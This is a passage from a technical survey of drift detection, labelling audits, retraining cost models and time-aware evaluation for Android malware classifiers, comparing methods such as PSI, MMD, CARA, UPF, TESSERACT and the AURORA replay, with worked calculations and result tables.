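| Classifier for old against new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI with a fixed cut-off is unusable on small batches. MMD never detected the change in age, presumably because one feature in 14 barely affects the similarity between whole records.

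The study is small, and its figures for corrected tests are unreliable. Singh gives the Bonferroni level for 14 features as about 0.007, but 0.05 ÷ 14 is 0.0036. Singh also reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it. MMD ran on 1,500 drift-free days, where a 5% test should raise about 75 false alarms. The averages in the tables imply nine, close to what a level of 0.007 would give. Singh therefore probably ran the tests at the corrected level both times, so the table above provides little evidence about uncorrected tests.

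A random draw from the reference data also differs less from that data than a real stable day can, because a real day may fall on a weekend or holiday, or during a malware campaign. Prati and de Faria trained a classifier once, tracked its accuracy on each class, and chose the alarm threshold so that only 5% of drift-free runs, made by drawing records at random, would raise an alarm. They then applied the same threshold to two real streams in their original order, half-hourly records from an electricity market and a list of airline flights. They had added no drift, but between 68% and 99% of the runs raised an alarm.

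One cause of false alarms is that neighbouring records resemble each other, so errors cluster. On the electricity data, the variance of the running error rate was nine times what independent records would give, so an average over 900 records is about as reliable as one over 100 independent records. For an error rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7, and a threshold based on 0.7 would flag ordinary variation as drift.

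The other cause is real drift in the streams, so some of these alarms were correct. After Prati and de Faria corrected for the clustering, the alarm rate of their main detector fell from 99% to between 22% and 25% on the electricity data, and from about 75% to about 48% on the flight data. They could not tell which of the remaining alarms were false.

Calibrating thresholds on data in its original order removed the false alarms, but the detector then missed most of the changes in deliberately corrupted electricity data. It had caught 91% to 97% of them before the correction and caught 9% to 29% after it. Malware arrives in campaigns, so an operator should expect the same problem and calibrate on past months in the order they arrived, not on shuffled samples.

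### Changes that unlabelled tests miss

Suppose a company's analysts decide in July that apps which upload the user's contact list count as malware. Each month, 200 of the 4,000 new apps do this, and their correct label was "benign" through June. The apps stay the same. The classifier made 200 errors in June, none of them on these apps. In July it still labels them benign, so it makes 400 errors, and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

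No unlabelled test can detect a change in the labels alone, because each one computes its result from the apps' features or from classifier outputs that depend only on those features. The features in July follow the same distribution as in June, so any number computed from them does too. The PSI and MMD vary only by chance, and a classifier trained to tell June from July gets about half of the apps right. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and checks it on benchmarks from two domains, where changing only the labels moved none of its unlabelled measures.

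Tests on unlabelled data are useful when inputs and labels change together, and *Time to Retrain?* identifies this as the assumption behind them. Malware often meets this assumption because a new family usually brings new code. But a family like Mecor, which two detectors classified as benign, may hardly change the distribution of features.

### Changes that do no harm

A test can also raise an alarm about a change that does not matter. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and ran it on photographs from the other side. Their drift tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found drift (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly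 to the right, but the drift had a negligible effect on accuracy.

Large batches make such alarms common. With 100,000 samples on each side, a three-bin PSI of 0.00012 is statistically significant. *WATCH* (2025) gives the example of a medical diagnostic tool that may be unaffected by somewhat younger patients but affected by patients much older than those in its training data. The paper's monitor adapts to mild shifts, like the one toward younger patients, so that they don't raise alarms.

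One way to avoid alarms about harmless changes without using labels is to monitor only what the classifier uses. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count the samples that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. On ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, this gave far fewer false alarms than tests of the features. However, the count depends only on the inputs and cannot reveal mistakes the classifier makes confidently. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) also raises alarms without labels, and requests labels only to confirm them. This saves labels, but drift that raises no alarm is never checked against labels.

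### A small random audit

The remedy for both problems is to measure the error rate on a few randomly chosen samples that experts label every month. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the usual approximation for the number of labels is

((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 150

The factors 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. The exact rates differ a little because the number of errors must be a whole number. An alarm at 12 or more errors in 150 has a false alarm rate of 7% and detects the rise 83% of the time, while an alarm at 13 or more has rates of 4% and 75%.

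At two and a quarter minutes each, 150 labels take under six hours but use three quarters of a budget of 200. The operator could label 50 apps a month and pool three months of labels, but this delays the alarm. Small changes take many more labels to detect, about 820 for a rise from 5% to 7%. A random sample also contains few malicious apps. If a tenth of the apps are malware, 150 labels include about 15 malicious apps, so an estimate of recall could easily be off by 12 percentage points.

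An operator who relies on existing labels, from the samples with the highest drift scores, can miss a rise in the batch's error rate. In the June example, the top 200 apps might contain 60 of the 200 errors, an error rate of 30%, while the other 3,800 contain 140. If the apps that upload contacts have low drift scores, July's top 200 will again contain about 60 errors, so the error rate among the labelled apps will stay at 30% while the true rate doubles.

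Selective labelling also distorts measured recall. In one simulation by Prati and de Faria, experts labelled every sample that the model accepted but only 10% of those it flagged. Recall computed from the labelled samples was 0.43 too low. Weighting each labelled sample by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a flagged one counts ten times, reduced the error to 0.03. On real fraud and network intrusion data with simulated audits, the weighted estimate was within 0.005 of the true value. Weighting cannot correct the estimate when experts label only the samples with the highest drift scores, because the others had no chance of selection.

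The operator could also use a mixture, labeling the top 150 apps and a random 50 of the remaining 3,850, and counting each of the 50 as 77 apps. With 45 errors among the top 150 and 2 among the 50, the estimate is 45 + 2 × 77 = 199 errors, or 5% of the 4,000 apps. This saves labels but makes the estimate considerably less precise, since one more error among the 50 would raise it by almost two percentage points.

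Machine-made labels can recover some of that precision. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model, such as a language model, to label the remaining samples, and uses the random audit to correct that model's bias. Suppose the classifier's error rate on the unaudited apps is 8% by the language model's labels. On the audited apps, it is 9% by the language model's labels and 10% by the experts'. The corrected estimate is 8% + (10% − 9%) = 9%. This estimate is right on average however poor the language model is, and it is more precise than the audit alone if the language model is good.

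Their monitor also limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment, so the audit can be repeated every month without exceeding that limit. With a plain 5% test, a year of monthly audits would raise at least one false alarm 46% of the time. However, the monitor tests the average error rate since deployment, so a long stable period can delay the alarm considerably. For example, after a year at 5% and three months at 10%, the average is only 6%.

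## Deciding when to retrain

An alarm shows that the data or the error rate has changed, but the resulting errors may cost less than a new model. An operator can ignore alarms and retrain on a fixed schedule, such as every month, or retrain after every alarm. The operator can also retrain only when the estimated saving from a new model exceeds its cost, but this is more demanding because it requires a price for errors and for retraining.

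### Pricing errors and retrainings

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the two prices together. If c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions in each period, then

total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c ÷ (e × N)

The error rate in each period is that of the most recent model. The ratio α expresses the price of a retraining as an error rate. Suppose a retraining needs 400 expert labels at 50 dollars each, an error costs 5 dollars, and the classifier makes 100,000 predictions a month. Then α is 20,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.04, so one retraining costs as much as a four-percentage-point increase in the error rate for one month.

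How often to retrain depends on how fast the model's error rate rises. If it rises by one point in each month after a retraining, and each extra point costs 5,000 dollars a month, then the extra error over a three-month cycle is 0, 1 and 2 points, which costs 15,000 dollars. With 20,000 dollars for the retraining, the total is 35,000 dollars, or about 11,700 dollars a month. The table leaves out the errors that a newly retrained model would make, because the operator pays for those under every schedule.

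| Months between retrainings | Monthly cost in dollars, error grows 1 point a month | Monthly cost in dollars, error grows 0.2 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 10,500 |
| 3 | 11,700 | 7,700 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 6,500 |
| 6 | 15,800 | 5,800 |
| 12 | 29,200 | 7,200 |

If the error rate grows by g a month, the best interval between retrainings is about √(2α ÷ g) months, which gives 2.8 and 6.3 here. The square root makes the interval less sensitive to errors in the inputs. An operator who wrongly thought a retraining cost 40,000 dollars would retrain every four months instead of every three, and would pay only 7% more than necessary.

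The choice of costs to include in c matters more. In the monthly loop of Chen and colleagues, experts label 200 apps every month and retraining takes ten minutes of computing. The operator pays for the labels whether or not a model trains on them, so c should include only computing and checking. If those cost 500 dollars, α is 0.001 and retraining every month is clearly best. It costs 500 dollars a month, while retraining every second month costs 2,750 dollars a month at one point of growth. Retraining less often saves money on labels only if the experts also label fewer apps.

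### What an alarm has to save

Malware often arrives in campaigns, so the error rate may jump instead of growing steadily. Retraining in response to an alarm can then work better than retraining on a schedule. Suppose that twice a year, at unpredictable times, a change raises the error rate from 5% to 10% until the next retraining. Each change costs 25,000 dollars a month. Retraining every three months leaves each change in place for two months on average, and no other fixed interval is cheaper.

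A free alarm that always came after one month and was never false would halve the yearly total. A monthly random audit is more realistic. As calculated earlier, it needs about 150 labels to detect this rise 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, which costs 7,500 dollars a month at 50 dollars per label.

| Policy | Retraining, dollars a year | Extra errors | Audit labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
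| Every three months | 80,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Free and perfect alarm | 40,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Alarm from a monthly audit | 50,000 | 62,500 | 90,000 | 202,500 |

The audit costs more than it saves. If the operator also trained on the 150 audit labels from each alarm month, the total cost would fall to about 184,000 dollars, roughly what the schedule costs.

A drift alarm that uses only unlabelled data costs almost nothing to run, but it does not measure the loss from drift. If it goes off because of a change that raises the error rate by half a percentage point, which costs 2,500 dollars a month here, a new model would take eight months to pay for itself.

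### Forecasting the saving

Deciding whether to retrain by expected saving requires forecasts of error rates, including those of models not yet trained. Regol and colleagues make these forecasts by measuring each past model's error rate on each later dataset and fitting a linear regression to the results. The inputs are the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data has shifted. A simple regression suits the problem because there are few error rates to fit. In one of their tests, seven past periods gave only 21.

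The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) turns each forecast into a probability distribution over possible error rates. It then adds up the cost of all remaining periods, once with retraining now and once without, and applies the same rule to later decisions.

Suppose two months remain, α is 0.04, and the monthly forecasts are 9% and 10% for the current model and 6% and 7% for a new one. In units of e × N, keeping the current model costs 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 and retraining costs 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.17, so retraining is cheaper. With only one month left, keeping the current model would cost 0.09 and retraining 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, so the operator should keep it. The decision therefore depends on how many periods the operator plans for.

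UPF compares the 95th percentiles of the totals, not the averages used in this example, so it favours the choice whose bad outcome would cost less. When Regol and colleagues used the median instead, costs were higher on five of six datasets.

They also prove that if two consecutive models never differ by more than L in error rate on the same data, the best plan over T periods has at most T − √(α ÷ L) retrainings. In the example with one point of growth, a year that begins with a fresh model leaves eleven monthly decisions, so the limit is 11 − √(0.04 ÷ 0.01) = 9. The best plan has three, so the limit is loose, and it is mainly useful for ruling out retraining altogether when α is very large.

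### How CARA differs

The closest alternative is the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), which Mahadevan and Mathioudakis designed around the inputs that users submit (*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, 2023). In their example, a property firm's customers ask only about mansions. If new sales data shows that prices have changed for studio apartments but not for mansions, retraining would hardly improve the model's answers.

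CARA therefore estimates the model's loss on each unlabelled input from its loss on labelled samples, giving more weight to similar ones. It does this once with the newest labelled data and once with the data the model trained on. The staleness cost is the amount by which the first estimate exceeds the second. One variant retrains when the staleness cost of a single period passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and a third at a fixed interval. CARA chooses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data and keeps it from then on.

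CARA counts only the loss beyond that of a fresh model, which is partly why Regol and colleagues present their objective as more general. Subtracting the fresh model's loss doesn't change the best schedule, because the errors of fresh models add the same amount to every schedule. The important difference is how CARA estimates the loss.

CARA's estimate is right only if a model trained today would do as well on today's data as the old model did when it was new. Suppose the old model's error rate has risen from 5% to 9%, but new malware is so hard to recognise that a new model's error rate would still be 8%. CARA would count four percentage points of staleness, but retraining would recover only one. UPF forecasts the new model's performance separately, so it can account for this. It also refits its regression as results come in.

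Both methods need a labelled dataset in every period, even when the operator keeps the old model. Skipping a retraining can still save computing, validation and deployment work. But if labels make up nearly all of c, as in the 20,000-dollar example, most of the saving disappears unless a small random sample is enough to measure the error rate.

### Tests on seven datasets

Regol and colleagues tested the policies on five real datasets and two synthetic ones, using ten values of α for each, from zero to the value at which even an operator who knew the future would never retrain. The table shows the area under the curve of total cost against α, where lower is better. Figures are comparable only within a row. The alarm is ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector, at the 5% level, and the fixed interval is the one CARA selected from past data.

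| Dataset | Fixed interval | ADWIN alarm | CARA, single-period threshold | UPF | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.899 | 2.810 | 2.720 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.406 | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Game critiques | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.753 | 3.737 | 3.951 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
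| Synthetic, inputs change | 0.468 | 0.453 | 0.384 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
| Synthetic, labels change | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.063 |

The alarm beat the fixed interval on six datasets, but by at most 6%, and it cost almost 10% more on the flight-delay dataset. CARA's threshold beat the alarm on every dataset except the wildlife photographs.

UPF had the lowest cost on six datasets and came just behind CARA on flight delays, although Regol and colleagues describe UPF as consistently better on all seven. Its lead over the best alternative was below 0.5% on three datasets, 5% on electricity prices, 8% on the synthetic data with changing labels and 18% on the wildlife photographs, where they ran only three trials. They also ran CARA on the estimated loss itself, without its subtraction, so the CARA figures may not represent the published method.

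The electricity data shows how the policies respond to price.

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA, single-period threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both prices because its test does not include cost. UPF adjusted to the price, but at the low price it retrained less than half as often as it should have. On the game critiques at low prices, UPF retrained about the right number of times but at the wrong moments, and policies that retrained more often did better.

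Regol and colleagues also tested UPF with wrong values of α on the game critiques. The total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off, which is consistent with the example above, where the square root reduces the effect of errors. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it, so an operator who is unsure of α is safer choosing a lower value.

### Alarm-driven retraining of malware detectors

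Experiments on malware mostly compare a detector that never changes with one that retrains on a schedule and one that retrains after an alarm. They count how many retrainings the alarm-based approach avoids, which is not always the same as counting labels.

Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, trained three Android detectors on apps from 2012 and tested them on the 28 quarters from 2013 to 2019. Each quarter had 300 benign apps and 30 malicious ones. They scored each detector by averaging the share of malware it found and the share of benign apps it classified correctly.

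Their alarm, the Page-Hinkley test, keeps a running total of how far each quarter's score falls below the average of the earlier quarters. Scores above that average reduce the total, though never below zero, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 0.02. With scores of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86, the shortfalls are 0.010 and 0.015, and their sum of 0.025 triggers retraining.

Retraining improved the three detectors by 15% to 23% over versions that never changed. With alarms, the detectors retrained seven or eight times instead of 28, which cut computing by about three quarters and lowered the average score from 0.80 to 0.77. This alarm saved no labels, although Molina-Coronado and colleagues list less labelling among the advantages of alarms. Its test needs the true label of every app in every quarter, so experts would have labelled all 9,240 apps under either policy.

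In a separate experiment, they did save labels by labeling only selected apps while still retraining every quarter. The average score stayed at 0.80 when the method of Chen and colleagues selected 45% of each quarter's apps, and was 0.78 when it selected 15%, or about 50 apps a quarter.

It is also unclear how many of the alarms reflected drift. With 30 malicious apps a quarter, missing two more lowers the score by 0.033, enough for an alarm. By a rough calculation, a detector that finds 85% of malware and never ages would raise an alarm by chance about once every four quarters, or seven times in 28. The detectors did age, so some alarms were probably genuine. But Molina-Coronado and colleagues did not test retraining once a year, which would have shown whether the timing of the alarms helped.

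Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, detected drift by comparing samples, without measuring errors. They put the samples of one malware family in date order, divided them into batches and clustered each pair of neighbouring batches. They treated a change in how well the clusters separated as a sign of drift. Retraining only at those points generally kept accuracy within 1% of retraining on every batch, with fewer models to train.

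In August 2026, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger study, which used 23,190 samples from five Android families and added two more alarms, the MMD test and a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine learns the region where most of a batch lies and raises an alarm when the share of samples outside it changes. Each batch had 50 samples, 30 for training and 20 for testing, and the classifier had to tell one family from another. The table gives average results for a small neural network with mid-range alarm settings.

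| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | all |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| One-class alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% |

These alarms could in principle save labels too, if an operator left each batch unlabelled until an alarm came. At 30 labels a batch, retraining on all 461 batches takes about 13,800 labels, and avoiding 65% of the retrainings would save about 9,000. But the experiment again demonstrated a saving only in computing, because Berruz Chungata and colleagues sorted the samples by family before forming the batches. An operator would have to know each new sample's family to do the same, and the family is the label the classifier is supposed to predict.

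The accuracy figures also favor retraining. For every batch, the researchers tried 100 settings of the model and kept the one that did best on that batch's own test samples. They argue that this affects all three policies in a similar way, but the model that never changed had this advantage on only one batch, while the model retrained on every batch had it each time. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 14 points. The researchers also used the test results to choose the alarm settings. Avoiding 65% of the retrainings amounts to retraining on about every third batch, so a comparison with a fixed schedule at that rate would have tested the alarm's timing.

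### When labels arrive late

Molina-Coronado, Regol, Berruz Chungata and their colleagues all make the true labels available as soon as a model needs them. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, simulated a labeling delay. They ran a continuously updating random forest on Android apps, with and without ADWIN, and supplied each label a set number of days after the app.

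With immediate labels, ADWIN greatly improved detection. With labels one day late, the forest without ADWIN did better overall, and the precision of the forest with ADWIN fell by half. Ceschin and colleagues explain that what the model is learning is already out of date when the detector signals drift. The usual delay is far longer than one day. In an earlier study they cite, antivirus engines took about 19 days to detect most new threats.

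This was one simulation of a model that learns from each sample as it arrives. A model retrained monthly should be much less sensitive to a one-day delay, because its training data is already about two weeks old on average. A 19-day delay would still matter. In the example with one point of growth a month, it would add about 3,200 dollars a month, because every new model would start 19 days out of date. The best interval would still be three months, because the extra cost is the same for every interval.

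Later methods partly address the problem. Berruz Chungata and colleagues raise alarms without using error rates, so late labels need not delay detection, but retraining still has to wait for labels. SEED deliberately waits before training on new labels, which makes its model less up to date but more accurate.

An operator can also pay for faster labels. Over a three-month cycle, the 19-day delay costs about 9,500 dollars, or 24 dollars for each of the 400 labels. In this example, it would be worth paying an expert up to 24 dollars more per label for equally accurate labels without the delay.

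## Evaluating drift detectors over time

An operator comparing the costs of errors and labels needs error rates that will hold after deployment. Many published error rates are too low, either because the classifier was trained on data from the same period as the test data, or because the test data was easier to classify than a real stream.

### Why random splits inflate scores

Machine learning researchers usually test a classifier with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. With malware, this lets the classifier train on apps newer than the ones it is tested on. If a family of 50 apps first appears in June, a random split puts about 45 of them in the training data, which makes the other five easy to classify. In deployment, the classifier would have to classify the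 first members of the family without having trained on any.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, using Drebin's SVM and MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app's functions call one another. It compared cross-validation with training on 2014 apps and testing on apps from the next two years. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. In the results below, a tenth of the apps in both training and test data are malicious.

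| Classifier | Apps from | F1, cross-validation | F1, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's SVM | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin's SVM | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Cross-validation estimates how well a classifier would do if nothing changed, but an operator needs the figure in the last column. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security datasets can't provide that figure, because they are single snapshots, which show no drift however researchers split them.

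### TESSERACT's three rules

The first rule is that every training sample must be older than every test sample.

The second rule is that the malware and the benign software in each test month must come from the same period. If all the malware in a dataset predates a new Android function, a classifier can learn that apps using the function are benign, which doesn't help it recognize malware. Breaking this rule raised the F1 of Drebin's SVM from 0.58 to 0.77 on the smaller collection but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 on the larger one, so the error can go in either direction.

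The third rule is that the share of malware in the test data must match the share in the real world. Take a detector that finds 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it finds 80, misses 20 and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector finds 720, misses 180 and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a cross-validated test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

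Pendlebury and colleagues set the share of malicious apps at 10% for Android, roughly in the middle of estimates from 6% to 18.8%. The rule applies only to test data, so an operator may train on any mixture that works. When they raised the malicious share of the training data from 10% to 25%, Drebin's SVM missed 2,815 malicious apps over two years instead of 3,851, but wrongly flagged 2,156 benign apps instead of 965.

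### Area under time

A test in time order produces one score per month. To compare classifiers, Pendlebury and colleagues reduce the series to a single number, the area under time (AUT). For a monthly score f, such as F1, over N months:

AUT = [sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) ÷ 2] ÷ (N − 1)

Area Under Time (AUT) is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin's SVM, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for DeepDrebin. MaMaDroid had the highest score of the three in the original papers.

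AUT does not show whether a classifier is improving or getting worse. A classifier with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 has an AUT of (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.733. Another with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 has the same AUT, (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.733. An operator choosing a classifier for the fifth month would want the second, because it is improving while the first is getting worse.

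The two classifiers differ in their Theil–Sen slope, which is −0.083 per month for the first and +0.083 for the second. This slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of months, so a single bad month barely affects it.

AUT also weights every month equally, however few samples the month has. One widely used collection has only 75 apps from December 2016, perhaps eight of them malicious. Excluding that month raised the average AUT of Chen and colleagues' hierarchical classifier on the collection from 0.46 to 0.49.

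A higher AUT may also just reflect more expert work. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore report it next to two costs, the number of samples that experts label and the number of predictions that the system withholds. For Drebin's SVM over 24 months, with labels chosen by uncertainty:

| Policy | Labels | Predictions withheld | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Uncertain predictions rejected | 0 | 10,283 | 0.72 |
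| 1% labelled each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5% labelled each month | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 10% labelled each month | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Everything labelled | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 |

Labelling about 30 apps a month raised AUT nearly as much as withholding 430 predictions a month, even though the comparison favours withholding because F1 excludes the withheld apps. With MaMaDroid, withholding predictions lowered AUT from 0.32 to 0.28.

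### How the dataset changes the result

Datasets that follow the three rules can still give different results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets that follow them, APIGraph and the one Barbero and colleagues used for Transcendent. Over the same years, 2014 to 2018, all five classifiers they tried had a higher F1 on APIGraph. They traced the gap to five choices researchers make when collecting data.

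Evaluating a drift detector over time requires choosing which date to use for each app. The date inside an app's code file is easy to forge, and newer build tools remove it. The date when VirusTotal first received an app is a poor guide to when it was uploaded to Google Play. For malware uploaded in 2023, VirusTotal's dates matched the upload dates no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend the upload date because it shows when users could install the app.

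Another factor is the starting year. The classifiers were trained on each year of the Transcendent collection in turn and tested on the next. The table shows AUT for three of them. One of the three, MalScan, uses the graph of calls between an app's functions.

| Classifier | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's SVM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
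| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A team that tested only on 2018 would have picked MalScan, which was far behind in the other three years. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck and propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over several starting years.

The source of the apps had the largest effect. A Drebin SVM trained and tested on Google Play apps reached an F1 of 0.78, but only 0.27 when tested on apps from other markets. F1 rose to 0.90 when the benign apps came from one source and the malware from the other, then fell to 0.08 when the researchers swapped the two sources in the test data, so the classifier had mainly learned to tell the markets apart. These tests used random splits, but the effect doesn't depend on time. In APIGraph, nearly all the benign apps are on Google Play, while 82% of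 the malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive. APIGraph supplied the older apps on which Chen and colleagues' method reached its F1 of 0.927, so part of that score may reflect where the apps came from.

The antivirus cut-off also matters, because a strict one leaves out many of the hardest files. APIGraph labels an app malware if at least 15 engines flag it, and leaves out apps with fewer detections. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the collection with lower cut-offs. The hierarchical classifier's AUT was 0.84 on the original, 0.83 with a cut-off of four and 0.77 with a cut-off of two.

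The last choice is how many apps to collect. None of the 42 Android datasets in their survey came with a justification for its size, and 40 did not follow at least three of the five recommendations.

### How Hypercube was built

Chow and colleagues applied their recommendations to build a new dataset, Hypercube. It contains only Google Play apps uploaded from 2021 to 2023, and an app counts as malware if at least two engines flag it. They calculated that a sample needs 19,645 malicious apps to represent all the malicious ones in the archive, then added nine benign apps for each, for a total of 196,450 apps.

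Hypercube is a hard test. Averaged over the starting years, Drebin's SVM reached an AUT of 0.43 on it and the hierarchical classifier reached 0.46. On a dataset with the same number of malicious apps but only 26,946 benign ones (42% malware), the two classifiers reached 0.59 and 0.60.

The task could be even harder with a lower share of malware. In a sample drawn without regard to class, only 206 of about 27,000 apps were malicious, or 0.8%. The researchers kept the share at 10% for consistency but acknowledge that it may be out of date. A detector that finds half of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign apps has an F1 of 0.63 when 10% of apps are malware and 0.36 when 0.8% are. Operators should therefore look at recall and the false alarm rate separately, and recalculate F1 for the share of malware in their own stream.

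Hypercube can also leave out new families, which a drift detector needs to catch. Chow and colleagues note that a sample that represents the whole population can miss rare families, and a new family is rare in its first weeks.

### Held-out families and replayed streams

One of the two main ways researchers test drift scores is to hold one malware family out of the training data, as in the tests where CADE reached its F1 of 0.96. They know which samples are drifting, so the result is exact, and the test shows whether a score can recognise a new class at all.

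A held-out malware family appears in the test set all at once and in large numbers. In a real month, a new family may contribute only a few apps, and the drift score has to distinguish them from updated benign apps and changed variants of old malware. The held-out family may also be older than the families in the training data, in which case the test is not in time order.

The second way is to replay a real stream through the monthly loop of labelling and retraining. This includes every kind of change in its natural proportion, and shows whether the labels helped the classifier later. But usually nobody knows which samples have drifted, so researchers count how many of the classifier's errors they found using the score.

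Drift is only weakly correlated with classifier errors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) divided samples into two-month windows, retrained a classifier in each, and compared several measures of drift with the change in accuracy in the next window. The correlation averaged about 0.2, so drift explained around 4% of the variation. With two-week windows, the best average correlation was 0.11. A drift measure can pass a held-out-family test and still predict later errors poorly.

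### The AURORA replay

*AURORA*, the October 2026 version of the study by Herzog and colleagues, is the most thorough replay so far. They used an extended release of Hypercube, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each classifier on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021, then gave it 400 labels a month. They used the first half of 2022 for calibration and report results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, averaged over five runs.

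There were ten classifiers. Six have appeared above: Drebin's SVM, DeepDrebin, a random forest, CADE, DRMD and the hierarchical classifier of Chen and colleagues. The other four were:

- SecSVM, an SVM that limits the weight of any one feature
- RAMDA, which combines an autoencoder with a classifier
- TIF, which trains a network to rely on features that stay useful from month to month
- MalCertain, which uses estimates of uncertainty to correct a network's predictions

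Herzog and colleagues tested CADE and the hierarchical classifier with two drift scores each, the method's own score and softmax confidence. They also ran four versions of Transcendent, pairing its inductive or cross-conformal variant with Drebin's SVM or DeepDrebin. In total, they tested sixteen combinations of classifier and score.

To judge a score, they first draw a risk-coverage curve. They rank a month's predictions from most to least confident and keep only the top part. Coverage is the share of predictions they keep, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. With a good score, risk is near zero at low coverage and rises to the classifier's ordinary error rate at 100% coverage.

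The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverages. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one is ranked least confident, which is the best possible ranking, the risk is 0 at the first four coverages and 0.2 at the last, so the area is 0.04. If the wrong one is ranked most confident, the risks are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, and the area is 0.46. The excess area (E-AURC) is the area minus that of the best possible ranking, multiplied by 100, so it is 0 in the first case and 42 in the second. Confident errors increase the area most because they stay in the kept set at almost every coverage.

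The excess area depends partly on how many errors the classifier makes, so Herzog and colleagues read it together with F1. They also measure error capture at the budget, the share of a month's errors that fall among that month's 400 most suspect apps, which an operator can relate directly to a month's work.

### What the sixteen scores achieved

In the table, a point is 0.01 of F1. The fifth column shows how F1 changes when the system withholds its most doubtful predictions and researchers score only the rest. The rejection cut-off is the rolling one that aims to withhold 400 apps a month, and the last column gives the average number it actually withheld.

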